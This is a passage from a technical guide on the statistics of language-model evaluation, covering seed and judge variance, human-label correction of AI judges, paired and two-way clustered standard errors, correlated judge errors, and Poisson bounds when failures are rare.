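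- *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.18 to 0.55 points over five pretraining runs. They were below the i.i.d. standard error on five of six benchmarks, so these runs give little evidence of a global factor.

*Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters from eight seeds and also found large differences on many benchmarks. These differences remained substantial even when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights varied.

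Most of these estimates are imprecise. With three runs and normally distributed scores, a 95% interval for $\tau$ extends from about half to about six times the observed standard deviation.

### Decoding seeds and repeated answers

When papers report results "over three seeds", these are often decoding seeds, which control the random choices a trained model makes while writing its answers. Even when a whole run uses one decoding seed, it produces different, practically independent random numbers for each item, so the resulting noise belongs in $e_i$ and averages out over the benchmark. Changing the decoding seed doesn't change the model's weights, so it gives no information about training variance.

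For example, *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) ran one model three times with different seeds and found standard deviations below 0.5 points on all five tasks it measured. The model chose the most probable word at each step, so its answers hardly varied. The paper warns against using these standard deviations to compare models, because they come from runs on the same items and leave out the error from choosing those items.

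Repeated answers or grades for one item have a similar limitation. If each item receives $K$ independent attempts, the variance becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X)=\tau^2+\frac{\sigma_x^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_\epsilon^2}{nK},$$

where $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance between items and $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is the variance between attempts at the same item. Increasing $K$ reduces only the last term. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that 44.7% of the variance in an AI judge's scores came from inconsistent grading of the same question. This makes a single grade unreliable, but it matters much less for an average over many items. In Sunkavalli's essay study, the corresponding noise contributes only about 1.4 points to the standard error of one judge's average, compared with 64 points from the choice of judge.

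### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to narrow the target to the expected score with this grader, format or checkpoint, which makes the shared factor a constant. This suits a company choosing between finished models, since its users will get those checkpoints, but not a claim that one training method is better than another. A claim tied to one AI judge may also be hard to check later, because the judge may no longer be available. A provider withdrew one of the 12 judges during Sunkavalli's study.

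The evaluator can instead sample several graders, prompt formats or seeds. If each of $k$ graders scores a separate set of items, the $k$ averages are independent, and the t interval for a small number of clusters applies. The table covers 5,000 items divided among graders whose offsets have a standard deviation of two points.

| Graders | Items per grader | Standard error (points) | Typical 95% margin (points) |
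|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,667 | 1.3 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 250 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Letting several graders score the same items requires a different formula, because the scores then share both items and graders.

An evaluator who has only one grader but trusts an earlier estimate of $\tau$ can add the square of that estimate to the squared i.i.d. standard error. This gives a margin of 4.1 points in the example, which is narrower than the margin from three graders when $\tau$ is unknown. But the estimate must come from similar graders and similar answers.

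Adding AI judges costs less than adding training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 seeds for each training recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% probability, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. They could afford neither. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much the score varies over the last checkpoints of a single run. This requires no extra training runs, but those checkpoints share a seed, so the method can't detect a shift common to all of them.

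### Correcting a judge with human labels

For an AI judge, a third option is to measure the offset by having people grade a random sample of the answers. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer and $q_0$ the probability that it rejects a wrong one. If the true accuracy is $\theta$, the judge's expected pass rate is

$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

With $\theta=0.70$, $q_1=0.95$ and $q_0=0.80$, the pass rate is 0.725, so the judge overstates accuracy by 2.5 points. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the average difference between the judge's grades and the human ones:

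$$\hat\theta=\hat p-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m(\hat Y_j-Y_j),$$

where $\hat p$ is the judge's pass rate on $n$ other answers, and $\hat Y_j$ and $Y_j$ are the judge's and the human grades on the $m$ labelled ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this estimate is unbiased at every sample size and has variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{r-b^2}{m},$$

where $r$ is the probability that the judge grades an answer wrongly and $b=p-\theta$ is the judge's bias. In this example, $r=0.095$ and $b=0.025$.

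With 5,000 judged answers and 500 human labels, the 95% margin is 3.0 points. The 500 labels alone would give a margin of 4.0 points, and matching the combined method would take about 920 labels. More judged answers would barely narrow the combined method's margin, because most of the variance comes from the second term.

The Rogan–Gladen method, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests, instead solves the equation for $p$:

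$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+\hat q_0-1}{\hat q_0+\hat q_1-1}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) supplies confidence intervals for this type of correction. The denominator, called Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. As $J$ approaches 0, errors in the estimated rates produce much larger errors in the corrected score. An evaluator can reuse $q_0$ and $q_1$ for other systems, provided that the judge makes errors at the same rates on all of them.

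A few human labels can remove a large offset. In Sunkavalli's study, grading 100 essays by hand for each version of Claude Sonnet reduced the spurious drop of 133 points to almost zero on average, with a remaining error of about 6.6 points. Individual grades improved much less, because judges also disagree about particular essays. Human graders can share a bias too, so the corrected score estimates the score those graders would have given.

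### Comparing two models on the same items

Many evaluations need only the difference between two models, $A$ and $B$. When both answer the same items under the same judge, the average difference is

$$\bar X^A-\bar X^B=(\theta^A-\theta^B)+(F^A-F^B)+(\bar e^A-\bar e^B).$$

If the judge adds the same offset to both models' scores, the middle term is zero. Part of the item noise also cancels, because models tend to miss the same questions. Miller shows that pairing reduces the variance by $2\operatorname{Cov}(x^A,x^B)/n$, where $x^A$ and $x^B$ are the two models' expected scores on a question. If two models score 72% and 70% on 5,000 items and their item scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing lowers the standard error of the difference from 0.91 to 0.64 percentage points. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* found that, in 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, an unpaired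 analysis typically needed 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one.

Even a judge that treats both models alike can distort the size of the gap. If $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the same for both, the equation for $p$ gives

$$p^A-p^B=J(\theta^A-\theta^B).$$

With $J=0.75$, a true lead of two points appears as 1.5 points, although the better model still comes out ahead.

An offset that favours one model doesn't cancel, and it can't be detected from the item-by-item differences. If $F^A-F^B$ has a standard deviation of one point across judges, the paired interval has 71% coverage in the example with 5,000 items and 30% with 50,000 items.

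Model judges favour answers from their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families judge each other's answers in 9,312 comparisons, with no model judging its own. A family received 6.7 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other judges (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). By comparison, the median gap between neighbours in the top ten of one public leaderboard was 1.09 points. The study compared different judges' verdicts on the same family, because a judge from the strongest family will seem biased if one only counts how often it prefers that family's answers. *CAREBench* (2026) found modest leniency of the same kind among Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

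*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge can reverse a comparison when its error rates differ between the two models. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B according to the answer key. Mistral Large, used as the judge, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3 points lower). It barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones ($J=0.09$) but did better with Qwen's ($J=0.38$). A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also scored Gemma 3 12B below Qwen, even though the two Gemma models belong to the same family.

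Correcting both models with one shared pair of error rates made the estimate worse, putting Gemma 3 behind by 33 points. With separate error rates, the Rogan–Gladen interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. A refined form of prediction-powered inference put Gemma 3 ahead by 14.9 points, which had the right sign, but its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 still missed the true value. Human labels therefore don't remove the need for an accurate judge. Separate corrections also need labels for each model, which doubles the cost of comparing two models.

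The wording of the judge's prompt can also favour one model. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), models' positions in a ranking on factual questions changed in 43.3% of comparisons between reworded judge prompts.

In a comparison of training methods, each trained model has its own seed, and the difference in scores has a variance of at least $2\tau^2$ if the seeds are independent. Using the same seed for both methods can remove some of this variance. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports results for 3-billion-parameter models trained from three seeds. The baseline score ranged from 54.0 to 54.5, but the gains from the method were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points.

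### Are MMLU-Pro's subjects random clusters?

Pairing also doesn't settle whether the items form clusters. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* examined the nine pairs of adjacent models in the top ten of an MMLU-Pro leaderboard. It calls a pair unresolved if the test has too few questions for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the observed size at the 5% significance level, which means the gap is less than 2.80 standard errors. Four of the nine pairs were unresolved when the questions were treated as independent, and six were unresolved when the 14 subjects were treated as clusters.

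The models ranked fourth and fifth were 6.6 points apart. Clustering reduced this gap from about 14.8 standard errors to 2.6, which is too small to resolve by the paper's standard, though still significant at the 5% level. The models ranked fifth and sixth were 1.9 points apart. Clustering reduced their gap from 4.0 standard errors to about 1.6, so it was no longer significant.

The number of unresolved pairs depends heavily on how the questions are grouped. Random groups gave four, half-subjects gave five, and four groups based on difficulty gave nine. The difficulty groups come from the ten models' own scores, and no benchmark builder samples questions by drawing a few difficulty levels at random. The result of nine therefore has no clear interpretation as sampling error.

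The paper also left out each subject in turn and resampled the subjects, and nearly always found five or six unresolved pairs. These checks show that no single subject is responsible for the result, but they don't show that subjects are random, which the resampling assumes.

Abadie and colleagues' criterion gives a reason not to cluster here, because MMLU-Pro includes all 14 subjects its builders chose. So for a claim about these subjects in these proportions, the relevant count is four unresolved pairs. The ordinary paired standard error is slightly too large for such a claim, by about 2% for the fourth and fifth models, because differences between subjects no longer count as chance variation.

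A claim about academic subjects in general would rest on only 14 observations, which were not drawn at random. Clustering has a large effect for the fourth and fifth models because the gap between them varies a lot from subject to subject. A different mix of subjects could therefore change that gap considerably, however many questions each subject contains.

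## What if items are crossed with several graders or prompt wordings?

Suppose $C$ graders each score the answers to the same $R$ questions, which statisticians call a crossed design. Every grade is an item, so $n=RC$. A grade shares its question with $C-1$ other grades and its grader with $R-1$, so it has $D=R+C-2$ neighbours.

The same graph describes $R$ questions asked in $C$ prompt wordings, as well as MGSM, where 250 problems in ten languages give $D=258$. It applies only if the target of inference extends beyond the graders, wordings or languages used. If these are fixed, they create no edges, and clustering by question is enough.

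### Why thousands of questions don't make up for three graders

The simplest model has an effect for each question, an effect for each grader and a residual:

$$X_{ij}=\theta+a_i+b_j+e_{ij},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\bar X)=\frac{\sigma_a^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_b^2}{C}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{RC}.$$

The total score then has variance $v^2=RC\,(C\sigma_a^2+R\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2)$. If the question and grader effects are both real, $v$ grows like $\sqrt{RC(R+C)}$. The central limit theorem of Janisch and Lehéricy requires $(D+1)/v$ and $n(D+1)^2/v^3$ to approach zero, and here both behave like

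$$\sqrt{\frac{R+C}{RC}}=\sqrt{\frac1R+\frac1C}.$$

So $1/R+1/C$ must approach zero, which requires both $R$ and $C$ to grow. With three graders, the sum never falls below one third. The average score always includes the mean of the three grader effects. If half of all graders are lenient and half are equally strict, that mean can take only four values.

An evaluator can't use the condition to decide how many graders are enough. When there are many questions, $(D+1)/v$ is about $1/(\sigma_b\sqrt C)$, so if grader effects are weak, the error bound is useless for any realistic number of graders. But in this model the average is the target plus three separate averages of independent terms, so the classical central limit theorem applies to each average.

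Suppose there are 1,000 questions and the standard deviations are 0.35 for question effects, 0.03 for grader effects and 0.3 for the residual. With three graders, the questions contribute 1.2 squared percentage points to the variance of the average, the graders 3.0 and the residual 0.3. The true standard error is therefore 2.13 points. Grader effects account for two thirds of the variance, even though their standard deviation is only three points.

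An evaluator who clusters by question alone leaves out this part. The graders' mean effect cancels out of the deviations, as it does with a single grader, so the estimated standard error is only 1.23 points.

| Graders | True standard error (points) | Coverage when clustering by question alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.13 | 74% |
| 10 | 1.49 | 87% |
| 30 | 1.25 | 92% |
| 100 | 1.15 | 94% |

Adding questions makes coverage worse. With 10,000 questions and three graders, the true standard error is still 1.78 points, but the estimate falls to 0.39 and coverage falls to 33%. MacKinnon and colleagues describe a similar effect in simulations with nested clusters, where clustering too finely does more harm as the clusters get larger.

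Spreading the same 3,000 grades over more graders helps much more. If 30 graders each score 100 of the 1,000 questions, every question still gets three grades, but each grade has 101 neighbours instead of 1,001, and the standard error drops from 2.13 to 1.35 points. With AI graders of similar price, this design costs about the same.

### The two-way clustered standard error

To account for both kinds of sharing, the evaluator can cluster by question, cluster by grader, add the two variances, and subtract what they both contain. With $d_{ij}=X_{ij}-\bar X$,

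$$\widehat{SE}^2=\frac{1}{(RC)^2}\Bigl[\sum_i\Bigl(\sum_j d_{ij}\Bigr)^2+\sum_j\Bigl(\sum_i d_{ij}\Bigr)^2-\sum_{i,j}d_{ij}^2\Bigr].$$

The last sum is subtracted because the first two count each squared deviation twice, once in its question's total and once in its grader's. The full expression is the neighbourhood variance estimator for a crossed design, and like other versions of that estimator, it can be negative. For example, it is negative when every question passes with exactly half of the graders and every grader passes exactly half of the questions, because the first two sums are then zero.

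The following grades are the scores from the earlier example with four passages, now read as three graders scoring four questions.

| Question | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The squared question totals sum to 5, the squared grader totals to 2, and the individual squares to 3. The two-way variance is therefore (5 + 2 − 3)/144, and the standard error is 16.7 points. Clustering by question alone gives a standard error of 18.6 points, so the more general two-way method produces a narrower interval here, even though the graders clearly differ in leniency.

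*Jackknife Inference with Two-Way Clustering* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2024) proposes calculating the two-way standard error and both one-way standard errors, then using the largest. This rules out negative variance estimates and misleadingly small standard errors. Another option is to leave out the subtracted term, but if the grades are independent, the estimated variance is about twice the true variance. The paper also extends the jackknife to two-way clustering by leaving out one cluster at a time in each direction. In its simulations, combining this jackknife with the largest-of-three rule often gave surprisingly accurate results.

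A panel of three provides little information about graders in general, whichever of these methods is used. In the example with 1,000 questions, the uncorrected two-way variance estimate averages only 67% of the true variance. If the effects are normally distributed, using this estimate with a critical value of 1.96 gives about 83% coverage. Evaluators usually apply the small-sample factors and take the critical value from the t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the smaller number of clusters minus one. For three graders this value is 4.30. Coverage then rises to about 99%, but the margin of error is typically 7.6 points, compared with 4.2 if the evaluator knew the true standard error. With 30 graders the typical margin is 2.5 points.

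Using the t value makes the interval too wide here because it treats the whole variance as poorly estimated, although the part from the 1,000 questions is estimated well. A crossed random-effects model estimates $\sigma_a^2$, $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ separately. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends such a model, with sessions and prompts as the crossed factors, for studies that give the same prompts in many separate sessions. It uses Satterthwaite's approximation, which sets the degrees of freedom from each source's share of the variance. In the grading example, this reduces the typical margin to about 5 points, with roughly 93% coverage. However, the basic model assumes that a strict grader is equally strict on every question, apart from independent noise.

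### When only products of effects remain

If grader effects depend on the question, the average may not be close to normal, however many questions and graders there are. Suppose a system's answers are long or short with equal probability, and half of all graders pass only long answers while the other half pass only short ones. Let $s_i$ be 1 for a long answer and −1 for a short one, and let $g_j$ be 1 for a grader who likes long answers and −1 for one who likes short ones. Each grade is then

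$$X_{ij}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,s_i\,g_j.$$

Every question has an expected pass rate of 50% across graders, and every grader has one of 50% across questions. There are no question or grader effects in the earlier sense, and no two grades are correlated. But the average depends on a product of two means, so

$$\frac{\bar X-\frac12}{1/(2\sqrt{RC})}=\bigl(\sqrt R\,\bar s\bigr)\bigl(\sqrt C\,\bar g\bigr)\;\longrightarrow\;Z_1Z_2,$$

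where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard normal variables. Their product is not normal. It is the same limit as in the consistency test with two groups of wordings. Janisch and Lehéricy's condition fails in this case, since without question and grader effects $v$ grows only like $\sqrt{RC}$.

Menzel (2021), in *Bootstrap With Cluster‐Dependence in Two or More Dimensions*, develops the general theory for averages of this kind. Their distribution may not be normal when observations in a cluster are dependent but uncorrelated. *Uniform inference for U-statistics of exchangeable arrays under degeneracy* (2026) studies another statistic in a model with the same two-group pattern and finds a non-normal limit however weak the interaction is, as long as its strength stays fixed.

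With the true standard error, the 95% interval would still contain the target about 93.5% of the time, and the 99% interval about 97%. Most of the undercoverage comes from estimating the standard error. For large $R$ and $C$, the ratio of the two-way variance estimate to the true variance approaches $Z_1^2+Z_2^2-1$. This limit averages 1 but is negative 39% of the time, and the interval then shrinks to a single point.

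Simulations in *Uniform Inference for Two-Way Clustered Data* (Hounyo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) agree with this calculation. They multiplied normally distributed row and column effects and computed the usual two-way interval 10,000 times for each grid size. The nominal 95% interval contained the true value in 61.9% of simulations with 25 rows and 25 columns, 61.2% with 50 of each and 59.7% with 100 of each.

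Chiang and Sasaki (2023), in *On Using The Two-Way Cluster-Robust Standard Errors*, argue that this is rare in practice. They say researchers should worry only if the data are a sum of very few products, with no separate row or column effects and no independent residual. If there are many products of similar weight, their sum is close to normal.

Adding an independent residual does not always make the limit normal. *Bootstrap with Clustering in Two or More Dimensions* (Menzel, 2017), an earlier version of Menzel's paper, gives an example that adds such a residual to a single product. The limit is a weighted sum of $Z_1Z_2$ and a third normal variable. This is closer to normal than the product alone, but it is still not normal because the product and the residual shrink at the same rate.

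For average accuracy on an ordinary benchmark, though, Chiang and Sasaki's conclusion is right, because questions differ in difficulty. In the example with 1,000 questions, the residual would account for only 7% of the variance with three graders and 2% with 30, even if it consisted entirely of products. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) models the verdicts of AI judges that choose between two options, and its model includes a product term, a judge's sensitivity times an item's quality signal. If the judges' average sensitivity isn't zero, this term also creates an ordinary item effect, and only the differences in sensitivity leave a pure product. The non-normal case is more plausible when an evaluator compares two equally good systems and the graders' tastes decide which one wins each question.

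### What resampling can and cannot repair

One natural bootstrap estimates the question effects, grader effects and residuals, draws from each group with replacement, and combines the draws into new grids. Menzel shows that this gives the right distribution when the question or grader effects are real. When there are none and all grades are independent, the bootstrap variance is three times the true variance, because noise in the estimated effects is counted as real differences, and the interval is 73% too wide. McCullagh had shown in 2000 that no scheme that simply resamples the original values can get the variance right in every case.

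Menzel's bootstrap first drops the estimated effects if they don't exceed a threshold. It also multiplies the residuals by one random number for each row and one for each column, which preserves their product structure. For any fixed pattern of effects, it gives the right distribution once the grid is large enough. In simulations by Hounyo and colleagues, it had about 96% coverage for pure products.

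The qualification "once the grid is large enough" matters because Menzel also proves that no method can estimate the distribution uniformly well. For any grid size, the estimate is still wrong for some patterns of effects. In the example with long and short answers, suppose that 55% of all graders prefer long answers, instead of 50%. Long answers then have a slightly higher expected pass rate, which changes the distribution of the average. But with 100 graders, the observed share typically varies by five percentage points by chance, so the data can't reliably distinguish 55% from 50%. With 10,000 graders, the same problem arises at 50.5%.

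Hounyo and colleagues simulated a case of this kind, with a row effect that weakens as the grid grows. The coverage of Menzel's bootstrap fell from 93.3% with 25 rows and columns to 92.2% with 100, because the effect was too small to pass the threshold. Menzel also offers a more cautious version that is valid for all such patterns but may give wider intervals than necessary.

Hounyo and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating a different average. They start with the smaller side of the grid, usually the graders, and randomly match each grader with a different question. No two selected grades share a question or a grader, so the grades are independent and the ordinary central limit theorem applies. One matching discards most of the data, so they average over several. The number of matchings has to grow more slowly than the number of graders, because an average over too many has the same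 non-normal distribution as the full-grid average. They recommend the cube root of the number of graders as a default, which is four matchings for 100 graders.

With this default, their interval had 94% to 96% coverage in all four designs they simulated. When the row and column effects were real, it was as short as the usual interval. For pure products with 100 rows and columns, it was 4.5 times as long as the interval from Menzel's bootstrap. The method is useless for a small panel, since with three graders it would base the score on only three grades.

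Resampling can't make up for having too few graders either. One in nine resamples of three graders contains the same grader three times, and the rest contain only two or three different graders. MacKinnon and colleagues consider several versions of the wild bootstrap usually more reliable than t critical values, but they write that none is theoretically satisfactory, because none can reproduce the covariances within both sets of clusters.

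### Judges that make the same mistakes

AI judges often make errors on the same answers, but this adds no edges between questions in the dependency graph. Grades of the same answer are already neighbours, so clustering by question is still valid if the panel is fixed and the questions are independent. The correlated errors only limit how much information each extra judge adds on a given question.

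If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the average of their grades on one answer is as precise as that of

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. This is the number of judges divided by the design effect, and it can never exceed $1/\bar\rho$.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families classify the relation between pairs of sentences. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority vote of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Five judges were equivalent to 1.96. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%, while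 Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the panel was equivalent to 2.35 and 2.48 independent judges, and the best single judge was more accurate than the panel.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten judges, made up of five small open models with two prompt styles each, provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. More capable judges made fewer errors but shared more of them. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the pairs they compared, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

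Repeated ratings from one judge are worth even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2026) asked seven open models to rate each answer ten times, under three prompt conditions. On 150 answers from a benchmark where exactly half the answers are correct, the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

| Grades on each answer | Average correlation | Worth in independent grades | Limit with unlimited grades |
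|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Ten judges (five open models, two prompt styles) | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Three highly capable judges from different providers | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Ten ratings from one judge | 0.50 to 0.93 | 1.1 to 1.8 | 1.1 to 2.0 |

These figures describe the noise on a single answer. Hossain and colleagues point out that they don't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. They don't give the precision of a benchmark score either, because a thousand questions with nine judges each still provide only a thousand independent question averages. In the 1,000-question example, replacing a fixed panel of three with a fixed panel of 30 would lower the standard error only from 1.23 to 1.12 points, even with independent residuals, because most of the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

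The correlation does invalidate an interval if the evaluator counts every vote as a separate observation. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of responses, each with ten votes, and tested whether the judges significantly preferred one side. When they treated all 1,000 votes as independent, the result was significant in 79% of the draws, compared with 52% when they used one observation per pair. Only the first test was significant in 28% of the draws, compared with at most 2% for two other categories of question.

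Errors that all judges make in the same direction are more serious, because they move the average score. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language model judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing any text. When Jev was confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. On six of seven sets of graded ratings, Jev and every language model also gave lower scores on average than the human raters. Two-way clustering measures how much judges differ, so it can't detect an offset they all share. The resulting interval may be valid for the average over judges of this kind but still miss the score people would give.

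## What if almost every item is passed or almost every item is failed?

On a saturated benchmark, a system passes nearly every item. In a test for rare harmful behaviour, it almost never shows that behaviour. Either way, the score depends on a few unusual items, which we call failures.

Suppose a system fails 0.3% of items, and an evaluator draws 1,000 independent ones. The expected number of failures is 3, but about 5% of runs have none, and the i.i.d. interval is the single point 0%. Another 15% of runs have exactly one failure, which gives an interval with an upper end of 0.296%, slightly below the true rate. Overall, the interval covers the true rate in 80% of runs. If the true rate were 0.29%, coverage would be 94%, because the interval from one failure would include it.

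Other ways of measuring the spread of the scores have the same problem. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes that bootstrap and Student's t intervals collapse to a point when every observation is zero. A design effect can't widen the interval, since it multiplies a standard error of zero. The rule-clustered intervals that De Silva and colleagues use would also collapse for a model with a perfect score.

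### Why more items may not help

The number of failures has variance $np(1-p)$, which is about 3 here, and the sum of third moments is also about 3. The classical bound on the Kolmogorov distance from normality is therefore roughly $0.469/\sqrt{np}$, which depends on the expected number of failures rather than the number of items. In this example the bound is 0.27 and the actual distance is 0.15.

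If the failure rate stays at 0.3%, a benchmark of 100,000 items produces about 300 failures and the bound falls to 0.027. But if the failure rate falls in proportion to the benchmark's growth, the expected number of failures stays at 3 and the distribution of the failure count never approaches a normal distribution.

### The Poisson approximation

A Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$ gives the count $k$ a probability of $e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k/k!$. It describes the number of rare, independent events well. Le Cam proved in 1960 that its error is small, and Chen and Röllin (2013), in *Approximating dependent rare events*, give a short proof of the bound

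$$d_{TV}\le\min\Bigl(1,\frac1\lambda\Bigr)\sum_ip_i^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that item $i$ fails and $\lambda=\sum_ip_i$. The total variation distance $d_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of counts. For 1,000 independent items with a failure rate of 0.3%, the bound is 0.003.

Louis Chen extended this to dependent events in 1975 by adapting Stein's method. A variable $Z$ has a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$ exactly when $\lambda E[f(Z+1)]=E[Zf(Z)]$ for every bounded function $f$. Let $I_i$ be 1 if item $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, let $M$ be the total number of failures, and let $M_i$ be the number outside the neighbourhood $N_i$. Since item $i$ is independent of $M_i$, we can add and subtract $p_iE[f(M_i+1)]$ for each item:

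$$\lambda E[f(M+1)]-E[Mf(M)]=\sum_ip_iE\bigl[f(M+1)-f(M_i+1)\bigr]-\sum_iE\bigl[I_i\{f(M)-f(M_i+1)\}\bigr].$$

The first difference is zero unless something in the neighbourhood fails. The second matters only if item $i$ fails together with at least one neighbour. For the functions $f$ that the proof needs, $f$ changes by at most $\min(1,1/\lambda)$ from one count to the next, which gives

$$d_{TV}\le\min\Bigl(1,\frac1\lambda\Bigr)(b_1+b_2),\qquad b_1=\sum_i\sum_{j\in N_i}p_ip_j,\qquad b_2=\sum_i\sum_{j\in N_i,\,j\ne i}P(i\text{ and }j\text{ both fail}).$$

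Arratia, Goldstein and Gordon (1989), in *Two Moments Suffice for Poisson Approximations*, put Chen's result into this form. They include a third term, $b_3$, for dependence on items outside the neighbourhood. This term is zero for a dependency graph. They define the distance as twice the usual one, so their bounds look twice as large.

The term $b_1$ is small when neighbourhoods are small and failures are rare. Dividing $b_2$ by $\lambda$ gives the average number of failing neighbours per failure, which must be close to zero. The birthday problem, one of Arratia and colleagues' examples, meets this requirement. Among 23 people there are 253 pairs, and each pair shares a birthday with probability 1/365. Like the agreements in the consistency test, these events are independent in pairs but not in larger groups. The normal approximation failed in that test, but the Poisson approximation works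 well for birthdays because matches are rare. The Poisson approximation gives a 50.0% chance of no shared birthday, and the exact answer is 49.3%.

### When failures come in groups

Failures can cluster among neighbouring items even when the maximum degree is small. In the chain, where each item compares two consecutive passages, the maximum degree is 2. But a misread passage usually causes two items to fail, so each failure has about one failing neighbour. With 1,000 items and a failure rate of 0.3%, 22% of runs have no failures, compared with 5% under the Poisson distribution.

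With larger clusters, even a slight correlation greatly increases the error bound for the Poisson approximation. For 50 templates with 20 variants each, an intraclass correlation of 0.01 raises the bound from 0.12 to 0.31, and at 0.05 the bound exceeds 1. Arratia and colleagues point out that under local dependence the bound is small only if the variance of the count is close to its mean, which requires a design effect near 1. The normal approximation can still work with a large design effect, as long as the standard error includes it.

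In the compound Poisson distribution, the rare events are groups of failures. The number of groups has a Poisson distribution with mean $\nu$, each group has a random size $B$, and the total number of failures is the sum of the sizes. This total has mean $\nu E[B]$ and variance $\nu E[B^2]$, and the probability of no failures is $e^{-\nu}$.

Suppose each of the 50 templates fails as a whole with probability 0.3%. The expected number of failures is still 3, but $\nu$ is only 0.15, so 86% of runs have no failures and nearly all the others have 20. The i.i.d. interval misses the target in both cases. The clustered interval contains it only when at least one template fails, so its coverage is 14%.

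For separate clusters, applying Le Cam's bound to the number of clusters with any failure gives an error of at most $50\times0.003^2=0.00045$. For overlapping neighbourhoods, Chen and Röllin describe a theorem by Barbour, Chen and Loh. Its general bound contains a factor $e^\nu$, where $\nu$ is the expected number of groups. This factor is 1.2 in this example but 22,000 when $\nu$ is ten. A better bound holds when large groups are rare enough.

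On a chain, the evaluator can also count only the first failure in each run of consecutive failures, which Chen and Röllin call declumping. This count is close to an ordinary Poisson variable and is zero exactly when the original count is zero.

### What can an evaluator conclude from zero failures?

When no item fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the highest rate at which a run without failures would still have a probability of at least 5%. For $n$ independent items, this limit is roughly $3/n$, because $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05. This approximation is known as the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning behind the rule, that seeing no events does not mean there is no risk, to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983.

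When failures come in groups, the limit applies to the expected number of groups, so the limit on the failure rate is about $3E[B]/n$. The table gives exact values for 1,000 items.

| How items fail | Failures per group | 95% upper limit after zero failures |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 | 0.30% |
| In pairs along a chain | 2 | 0.60% |
| In whole templates of 20 | 20 | 5.8% |

The evaluator can't tell from the run which row applies, because without failures the estimated intraclass correlation is zero divided by zero. The evaluator has to use other results, such as the failures of earlier systems, to judge whether variants of a template tend to fail together. Those systems may fail for different reasons, so a correlation estimated from them is less certain here than for an average score.

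A common shortcut is to divide the number of items by the design effect and use the result as an effective sample size. The next table compares this shortcut with the beta model for clusters that Bowyer and colleagues used, at several fixed correlations. Both columns are for zero failures on 50 templates with 20 items each.

| Intraclass correlation | Limit from the effective sample size | Limit from the beta model |
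|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 0.01 | 0.36% | 0.33% |
| 0.1 | 0.86% | 0.55% |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.74 | 4.4% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 5.8% | 5.8% |

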